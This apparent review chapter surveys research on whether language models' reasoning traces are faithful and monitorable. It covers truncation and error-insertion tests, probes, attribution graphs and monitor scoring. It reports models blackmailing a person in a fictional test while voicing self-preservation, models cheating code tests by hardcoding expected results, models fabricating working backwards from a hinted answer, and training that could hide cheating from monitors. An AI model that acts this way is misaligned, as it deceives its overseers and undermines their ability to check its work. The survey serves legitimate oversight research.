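| Edit | What the researchers do | In the nurse's case | Failure it tests for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the trace after a certain sentence and ask for the answer | Keep only "18 × 15 = 270 mg" | Post-hoc reasoning: the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the trace |
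| Inserted mistake | Have another model write a wrong version of one sentence, then let the original model continue | "18 × 15 = 280 mg" | Post-hoc reasoning |
| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the beginning, then let the original model continue | "Eighteen times fifteen gives 270 mg" | Encoded reasoning: the choice of words carries information that a reader can't see |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with dots | "... ... ..." | Hidden computation: extra tokens help the model calculate, whatever text they contain |

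If truncating the trace changes the answer, the answer depended at least partly on the missing sentences. If a paraphrased trace leads to the same accuracy as the original, the gain from reasoning probably doesn't depend on a code hidden in the wording. If replacing the trace with dots gives no better accuracy than answering directly, extra computation alone can't explain why reasoning helps. Each test doesn't rule out the failures that the others check for. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, because they had no independent record of the model's internal reasoning to compare with the trace.

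Post-hoc reasoning isn't always unfaithful. A model might calculate the dose internally and then write out the same calculation. Truncating that trace wouldn't change the answer, but the trace would still describe how the model got it.

### Measuring truncation with the area over the curve

For the truncation test, the researchers count how often the model gives the same answer as it does with the full trace. Let m(x) be the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction x of the trace. The area over the curve is

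AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

Suppose the answers match in 0.4 of cases with no trace, 0.5 after a quarter of it, 0.7 after half, 0.9 after three quarters and 1.0 with all of it. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is

0.25 × (0.4/2 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0/2) = 0.70

and the AOC is 0.30. A trace that made no difference would have an AOC of zero. Higher values mean that more of the answers depended on the later steps. Easy questions push the AOC towards zero, because the model can answer them without a trace.

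### What the 2023 tests found

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question, which averaged four sentences. These are the results for five of the sets:

| Questions | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
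| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on each of the three sets with the lowest AOC. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a trace can influence answers without making them much more accurate. Paraphrasing the trace made almost no difference to accuracy, and filler didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight sets. A model trained to calculate over rows of dots might do better, since this one had probably seen little such text.

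Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, answers with and without a trace agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums.

These figures describe old models that were not trained to reason at length. But the likely explanation, that a model depends less on written steps when it can do the task without them, still applies. It also fits METR's later finding that when a model needs to write out its reasoning to use a clue, the trace reveals that it used the clue.

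### Corrupted traces in commercial models

In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Saffarini ran a similar test on eleven commercial models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7. The test inserts an error into a model's own trace, then asks the model for one answer that follows the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. The errors were wrong calculations, reversed logic, swapped facts and deleted steps. Each model completed 120 trials, one for each kind of error on each of 30 problems, for a total of 1,320.

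The overall faithfulness rate was 56.1%. It was 67% to 69% for the newest large models, 50% to 59% for older ones and 35% to 42% for the smallest. Each model had only 120 trials, so a rate near 68% has a standard error of at least 4 points. The groups clearly differ, but small gaps between individual models could be due to chance.

This trend is the opposite of the one from 2023, but the two tests measure different things. Saffarini instructs the model to follow the corrupted trace, so newer models may score higher partly because they follow instructions better.

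The companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, counts a narrower failure, in which the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on request but its answer doesn't change after the edit. This happened in roughly a fifth of trials. The model may have ignored its trace or silently corrected the error. Silent correction seems less likely because the models rarely identified the errors when asked, but a model could correct a figure without being able to report that it was wrong.

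### When the last line gives the answer away

Corruption tests can also make copying look like reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), a small open model, Qwen 2.5-3B, read finished solutions to school mathematics problems and then gave an answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the sentence that stated the final answer and repeated the test, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the model copying the final line, and very little from the arithmetic just before it.

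Garcia also left the working intact and changed only the final line. In the nurse's case, the correct calculation would end with the wrong line, "The answer is 13.5 ml". Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for one with 32 billion. The problem may therefore be small in the largest models, which the study didn't test. The problem also applies less directly to the 2023 tests that inserted mistakes, because the model itself wrote everything after the mistake, including the final line.

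Garcia recommends avoiding this confusion by checking where the trace states the answer and corrupting each part of the trace in turn. A test should also give the model the question without any trace. If the model can answer it without one, getting the same answer after corruption doesn't show whether the model used the trace.

### Replacing sentences with the model's own

An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. The model may also correct an inserted error a few sentences later and give the same answer, even though it was using the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address both problems by having the model write the replacement text.

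In one test, researchers keep the trace up to a chosen sentence, sample many next sentences from the model, and select those with the meaning they want to test, such as doubt about the plan. The model then continues from each one. They call this an on-policy edit, because the model could plausibly have produced the text at that point. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or contexts, are off-policy.

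The main test was a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Off-policy sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on how often models blackmailed him. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. They had no effect on the surrounding text in 11% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% for off-policy sentences. Handwritten edits can therefore make a trace look less influential than it is, at least in decisions of this kind.

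Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace, and call the number of attempts its resilience. They then compare the outcomes with and without the idea using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i in the two cases. The result is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

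Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. The experiment suggests that the statements about survival contributed very little to the decision to blackmail, although a reader of these traces might conclude that self-preservation motivated it.

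Resampling can also show how an unmentioned hint affects an answer. The researchers took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted increasingly long portions of it after the same question with the hint removed. The hinted answer became steadily more common as they added sentences. The bias was therefore spread over many small choices in the written reasoning, which supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument that a hint can influence a trace without being mentioned in it.

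The method can test only what the model might plausibly write. If almost every sampled sentence means the same thing, there are too few alternatives for a comparison. It also takes a lot of compute, since measuring one sentence can require generating a hundred or more continuations.

### Judged and actual importance

*Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used resampling to find which sentences most influence the final answer. These typically set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked whether anyone could identify the influential steps by reading the trace.

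They measure importance with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from the text so far, s. Q(s, a) is the probability that it will do so after adding step a to s. In one geometry problem, adding a sentence about a possible error in the set-up left this probability unchanged, while adding a similar sentence about a possible error in one point's coordinates raised it from about 52% to 94%.

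The researchers estimated each probability from 50 continuations, which gives a standard error of up to 7 points. To reduce this noise, they combined estimates from neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run with extended reasoning turned off, met that standard.

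Language models that read the traces were poor at finding these steps. The best untrained judge achieved about a ninth of the score possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important in those traces, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the maximum of just over 60% that the noise allowed. In traces with correct answers, the figure was only 8% to 16%, against a possible 72%.

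Du and colleagues also added a misleading cue to 100 questions about everyday moral disputes. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, which suggests that the cue often determined the answer before the model began to reason.

A step with no advantage may still be necessary, however. If the model writes "270 mg" correctly every time, adding that step doesn't change the expected outcome, even if the later division depends on it. With extended reasoning, the share of traces likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and the researchers describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. Similarly, though, a high chance of success at the start may only mean that the model will reliably work out the answer on the page.

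### Erasing a step from the model's parameters

An unchanged answer may also mean that the trace was redundant. If someone removes "270 mg" from the text, the model can recalculate it from the question. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that editing the text therefore can't show whether a trace reflects what the model's parameters contain, so they edit the parameters instead.

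The model first writes a trace, which the researchers split into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to give that sentence's content words a lower probability while keeping its other outputs much the same. The altered copy then answers the question without writing a trace. If its answer differs from the original model's, the sentence counts as faithful. The whole trace counts as faithful if at least one of its sentences does.

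The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning identified faithful traces more often than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on a set of difficult school science questions, the rates were 39.6% for unlearning and 16.2% for inserting mistakes. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, so unlearning did not seriously damage the models.

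Tutek and colleagues consider their faithfulness rates a lower bound, because a model with two valid routes to an answer can lose one and still use the other. But accidental changes could also raise the rates. On the science questions, erasing a sentence changed 1.7% of Llama-3-8B's answers to other questions. If its answer to the original question were as likely to change by accident, a five-sentence trace would be wrongly counted as faithful about 8% of the time. On StrategyQA, a set of general reasoning questions, the same calculation gives about 20%, compared with a measured rate of 30.7%. The lower-bound argument is therefore convincing for the science questions but much less so for StrategyQA.

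Zaman and Srivastava note that the test also works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. That excludes questions where the written reasoning changes the answer, which are often the ones where a reader most needs that reasoning to be faithful. The method would also be hard to apply to the nurse's question, because the ability to multiply is harder to erase than a fact.

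People were poor judges of a step's importance in this study too. Their ratings of how well individual steps supported the model's answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing those steps.

### Faithfulness as information flow

The tests so far look for different failures, and Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, bring several of them into one definition. They treat reasoning as a path from the prompt P through the trace C to the answer A. In a faithful trace, the information that determines the answer follows this path, with no shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They set three conditions:

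- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the trace has little uncertainty, or entropy, about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the trace is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C. Changing the trace changes the answer.

The nurse's trace is sufficient if its arithmetic leads clearly to 11.25 ml. It is incomplete if the pharmacist's remark affects the answer without appearing in the trace, and unnecessary if the model would have answered 11.25 ml whatever it wrote. This definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because a trace that accurately describes a calculation the model had already done internally would satisfy theirs but fail the necessity condition.

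To measure the last two conditions, the researchers hide either the prompt or the trace from the model when it produces the answer. Suppose it normally gives 11.25 ml a probability of 90% and 13.5 ml 10%. If hiding the trace changes these to 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.37. If hiding the prompt changes them only to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04, so the trace influences the answer much more than the prompt does directly. A second set of measures uses gradients, which estimate how much the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token's internal representation.

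Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the measure based on hiding the trace ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. This is a good reason not to rely on the trace-hiding measure alone, but it is only weak support for the others, because a random measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

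The researchers also used the definition to change how they train models. In one version of reinforcement learning, only the positions of the trace's tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates, which discourages shortcuts from the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its traces revealed the hints' influence more often.

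Some of these disclosures may be superficial. In a related arithmetic experiment, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, even though that number could also appear in an invented calculation. The evidence from code repair is more convincing. Models learned to cheat by storing the expected test results in a table instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, their traces almost never showed this. After the modified training, they still cheated, but their traces included the code for the table much more often, where a reviewer could see it.

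## Measurements inside the model, and whether the kinds of faithfulness test agree

Researchers who have a copy of a model can also examine the numbers it computes between one token and the next. A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token, each layer takes in a list of a few thousand numbers, adjusts it and passes it on, and the last list determines the logits. These lists are the model's internal states, or activations. If researchers can already predict the 11.25 ml dose from these activations while the model is still restating the child's weight in the trace, the model may not have reached the dose through the written working.

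### Probes for early answers

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. They used two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 harder science questions.

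They compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace. One, forced answering, cuts the trace off and makes the model answer at once, as in the truncation test. In the other, a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option the model seems to have settled on, or replies "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided although its internal states already indicate the answer. They measure this by how much faster the monitor's accuracy changes over the trace than the probe's:

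rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 30% to 82%. The rate is |0.10 − 0.52| = 0.42, close to the measured value for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
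| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is convincing because it also appears with forced answering. The exact rates are less reliable. The rate would also be zero if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. The researchers instructed the monitor to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which widens the gap at the start. They also trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux questions, so on GPQA-Diamond, where overall accuracies were 68% and 51%, the probes could have missed answers that were present.

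In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence as soon as the question ended, but the trace still included a statement about needing to recall the term, followed by three passes through all four options. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer for an older version, then switched at about the point where the difference between versions came up in the trace.

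Changes of course in the text, such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", were about half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step) as in other traces (0.045). The claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is stronger than a twofold difference supports. The text and the probe's prediction also did not change in a consistent order.

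Much of the text on easy questions was redundant. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the later text still corrected a few answers.

Results for arithmetic can be quite different. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues found that models finished reading controlled arithmetic problems without having worked out the answers, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote. The nurse's question is closer to these problems than to one about a historical term, although a large model may be able to do such easy sums internally.

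### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that someone can extract the answer from the model's internal states, but not that the model used that information or that its later reasoning could not have changed the answer. A model might form a good first guess, check it in writing and usually confirm it. The probe would then usually be right from the start, even if the model would have changed its answer whenever the check failed.

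A probe can also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's states. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-R1, a simple probe that used one token's state was 32% accurate, barely above chance, while one that combined the states of many tokens reached 88%. As a control, they trained the second kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%. This is weak evidence that the probe wasn't computing the answer itself, because no probe could predict random labels for new questions, however much it computed.

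To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information. In activation patching, they copy internal values from one run into another and check whether the output changes. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of internal features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This made the answer significantly more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The result shows that those features affected the larger model's answers, but not whether the written steps described the features accurately.

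### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the internal features that led to an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Its neurons each respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features that often have a single recognisable meaning, such as Texas, or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they estimated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, then removed the features that contributed little.

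Because the replacement model only approximates the original, the researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is evidence that the model uses those features to produce its answer, which a probe can't provide.

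The graph for 36 + 59 showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other established that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do them. However, the model gave this explanation after answering, so it is a false self-report rather than a reasoning trace.

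Lindsey and colleagues also studied working that came before an answer. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the square root of 64. The model can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. In one case its working described using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the working changed to fit them, but the square root stayed correct whatever they suggested.

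Unlike a hint test, a graph might therefore show whether the model in the nurse's trace arrived first at the wrong syrup strength or at 13.5 ml. If the pharmacist's remark made the model misread the strength, the graph should lead from the wrong strength to 13.5 ml. If the model started from 13.5 ml, the graph should show it calculating 270 ÷ 13.5 = 20 and writing down a strength to match.

But the method's developers got satisfying insight from it on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of the computation, so the model may have done a calculation that is missing from the graph. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it can't explain why the model used the hint at all. The examples prove that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, but they don't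 show how often this happens.

### Reading internal states as words

A probe tests for something the researcher chose in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, instead translates an internal state into a list of likely words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens's target as verbalizable information, which a model doesn't output but could if asked.

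The lens estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect what the model goes on to write. For layer ℓ, it uses the average

J_ℓ = E[ Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ]

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the state at layer ℓ and token t, L is the last layer, and the sum covers the current token and all later ones. If raising one number in the state by 0.01 typically raises a number in the last layer by 0.03, the corresponding entry in J_ℓ is 3. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ estimates its effect on the last layer, and the model's usual final step turns that estimate into probabilities for words. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), averaging over many prompts separates a state's general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one context.

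If "pharmacist" ranked highly while the model was writing its division, we would have reason to suspect that the remark still mattered, even if the trace never mentioned it. The ranking wouldn't show whether the model followed or rejected the remark. The lens also replaces all the later layers with a single average effect, which may be wrong for a particular prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the readout mathematically as an expectation about future output and breaks it down into predictions of a few concepts a short way ahead. The readout may therefore reveal more about what the model is about to write than about what decided an answer several paragraphs later.

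### Human labels in place of ground truth

To check a detector of unfaithful traces, researchers need both traces known to be faithful and traces known to be unfaithful. Nobody has a direct record of a model's reasoning to compare with the text. Activations are available for open models, but working out what reasoning they represent is the problem the detector is meant to solve.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement instead. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. They looked for signs that the model had justified an answer it had already chosen, or that the steps didn't really connect the question to the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign.

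The researchers report agreement between the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The final values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, but only after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Even perfect agreement would show only that they saw the same things in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies here, and Shen and colleagues themselves call the visible signs substitutes for reasoning that they can't observe.

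The annotators labelled 52% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. Models may invent more when they don't know the answer. But mistakes may also make a trace look less faithful than it is, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods against the labels. They mainly report F1, a score that combines precision P (the share of flagged traces that the annotators labelled unfaithful) with recall R (the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged):

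F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These are averages over the four sets of questions, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Truncation | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Inserted mistakes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |

Truncation was hardly better than guessing for two of the models. The judge came closest to the annotators, but it had an advantage because it read the same text and looked for similar signs. If a model worked backwards from a hint and left no visible sign of this in its trace, both the judge and the annotators would probably miss it.

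### A detector built on internal readouts

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues used the J-lens to build a detector called VERITAS. They divided each trace into five parts and averaged the internal states within each part, layer by layer. They then compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and found the words, such as "provided" and "assess", whose J-lens directions best matched the difference. A simple classifier judged new traces by where these words registered, how strongly, and how the pattern changed over the trace.

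They tested it on the four FaithCoT-Bench sets and on 1,016 traces from BonaFide, a test set by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. In each BonaFide trace, the model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and the trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint. The cause of the answer is much clearer than in FaithCoT-Bench. But the labels have the same weakness as those in other hint tests, because a trace can omit the hint and still contain steps that the model used.

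The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful traces that a method classified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. These results use the internal states of Qwen3-4B:

| Method | BonaFide | Algebra | Logic | Misconceptions | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.505 |
| Language model judge | 0.581 | 0.673 | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.444 |
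| Probe on the last token | 0.819 | 0.730 | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.517 |
| VERITAS | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.719 | 0.768 | 0.641 |

VERITAS's lead over simple probes on BonaFide may come partly from how they were trained. In BonaFide, 87.5% of the traces are unfaithful, and Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer class when training VERITAS but not the simple probes. AUROC, the chance of ranking a faithful trace above an unfaithful one, doesn't depend on the classifier's cutoff. A probe that averaged over all the tokens had an AUROC of 0.898 on BonaFide, compared with 0.883 for VERITAS, but VERITAS kept its lead on the other four datasets.

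A more serious problem is that the internal states usually came from a model that hadn't written the trace. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces and four wrote the others, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal states outsiders can't read. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces through Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B and recorded that model's internal states. VERITAS therefore mostly measures how one model processes another's text. Its scores are evidence that the text contains signs of unfaithfulness that can be detected in a small model's internal states, but not that VERITAS observed the computation that produced the trace.

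Its accuracy also depends on the kind of question. When the researchers trained it on one FaithCoT-Bench set and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy. That is a drop from an average of 0.72 to about 0.64. Guessing would score 0.5, so the drop removes more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

### Whether the tests agree

Even the ranking of methods differs between these two papers, although both use the FaithCoT-Bench labels. Shen and colleagues found that the language model judge did much better than truncation on average. In Wang and colleagues' results with Qwen3-4B, truncation averages 0.63 on the same four sets and the judge averages 0.57. The papers used different scores, and Wang and colleagues' judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Which kind of test does better therefore depends a great deal on how researchers implement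 each one.

Prompt tests and trace tests often disagree about individual traces. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. Young found that even two ways of scoring the same hint test can disagree.

Training offers another way to compare measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) samples several traces for each question, ranks them by one faithfulness measure and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. It then scores the trained model on the measures not used in training. If all the measures tracked a single property, improving the score on one should improve the scores on the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which also reports this work, concludes that the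 measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should use them together.

The nurse's case shows how sound tests could disagree about a trace that reaches 13.5 ml from the wrong syrup strength and doesn't mention the pharmacist. The results would depend on how the model got there:

| Test | The remark made the model misread the strength | The model chose 13.5 ml first and worked backwards |
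|---|---|---|
| Does the trace mention the hint? | No | No |
| Does editing the arithmetic change the answer? | Probably | Probably not |
| Can a probe find 13.5 ml before the working starts? | Probably not | Probably |
| Would a human reader object? | Yes, the strength is wrong | Yes, the strength is wrong |

Only the trace edit and the probe might distinguish the two cases, and neither would show that the pharmacist's remark was the cause.

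Researchers can get closer to ground truth by designing the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes how Gur-Arieh and colleagues build tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place, so researchers can check directly whether the trace reports them. However, this works only for tasks built for the purpose, and a measure that performs well on them may still fail on an ordinary question like the nurse's.

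## What developers and evaluators report about the reasoning of deployed models

Faithfulness tests give conflicting results partly because they require a true account of a whole computation. A developer watching an agent usually needs to answer a narrower question, such as whether it is about to delete someone's files. Monitorability describes whether an observer can answer such questions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. The observer, called a monitor, is usually another language model, and the evidence often includes the reasoning trace.

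### From faithfulness to monitorability

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a trace can help a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. Suppose the nurse's model writes "270 ÷ 20 = 13.5" and doesn't mention that a pharmacist suggested 13.5 ml. A monitor that checks syrup strengths would catch the error, because the label gives 24 mg per ml, not 20, but a monitor looking for outside influence on the dose would find nothing. So it makes little sense to call a trace monitorable without naming the behaviour it should help detect.

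Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for relying on traces in this limited way in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. They call readable traces a useful but fragile opportunity and give two reasons why monitoring them might work.

A model's reasoning can appear in its trace for two reasons, necessity and propensity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the lower layers only as a written token, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. Propensity means that models often write out reasoning they could have done internally. Necessity is the firmer basis for monitoring, and it fits METR's finding that when a model could use a clue only by reasoning in writing, its trace almost always disclosed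 the clue. Korbak and colleagues treat faithfulness as only a proxy for monitorability because hint tests don't separate necessity from propensity, and most of them use simple questions.

When a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, some of that reasoning appears in the trace, but the incriminating part could still be missing. Some harmful actions may also need very little reasoning.

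### Training pressures on the trace

Korbak and colleagues name four developments that could make traces less informative:

- **More reinforcement learning on outcomes.** When training rewards only the result, nothing keeps the wording close to human language, and it may drift.
- **Direct supervision.** Rewarding a trace for being short, tidy or inoffensive changes how the reasoning looks, and may leave the reasoning itself as it was.
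- **Indirect pressure.** The same parameters write the trace and the answer, so training answers to please people can also change the traces. A developer who uses traces to find and fix cheating may, over several training runs, end up selecting models whose cheating doesn't show.
- **New architectures.** A model that can do more steps internally has less need to write them down.

The last of these became a public dispute after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further.

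### Scoring monitorability

OpenAI's standard tests come from a paper that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets. One model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a separate grader supplies the correct answer. There are three kinds of task:

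| Kind of task | What the monitor has to detect | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change in the input affected the answer | Did the pharmacist's remark change the dose? |
| Process | Which steps the model took, where only a few routes lead to the answer | Did the model work out the strength per millilitre? |
| Outcome property | A property of the output that researchers can check independently | Did the model use a strength that isn't on the label? |

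The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of runs without it that the monitor clears. It is the square of their geometric mean:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

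Like hint tests, intervention tasks need a correction for runs that would have reached the hinted answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a related score from a test set called MonitorBench:

score = min(F / R, 1)

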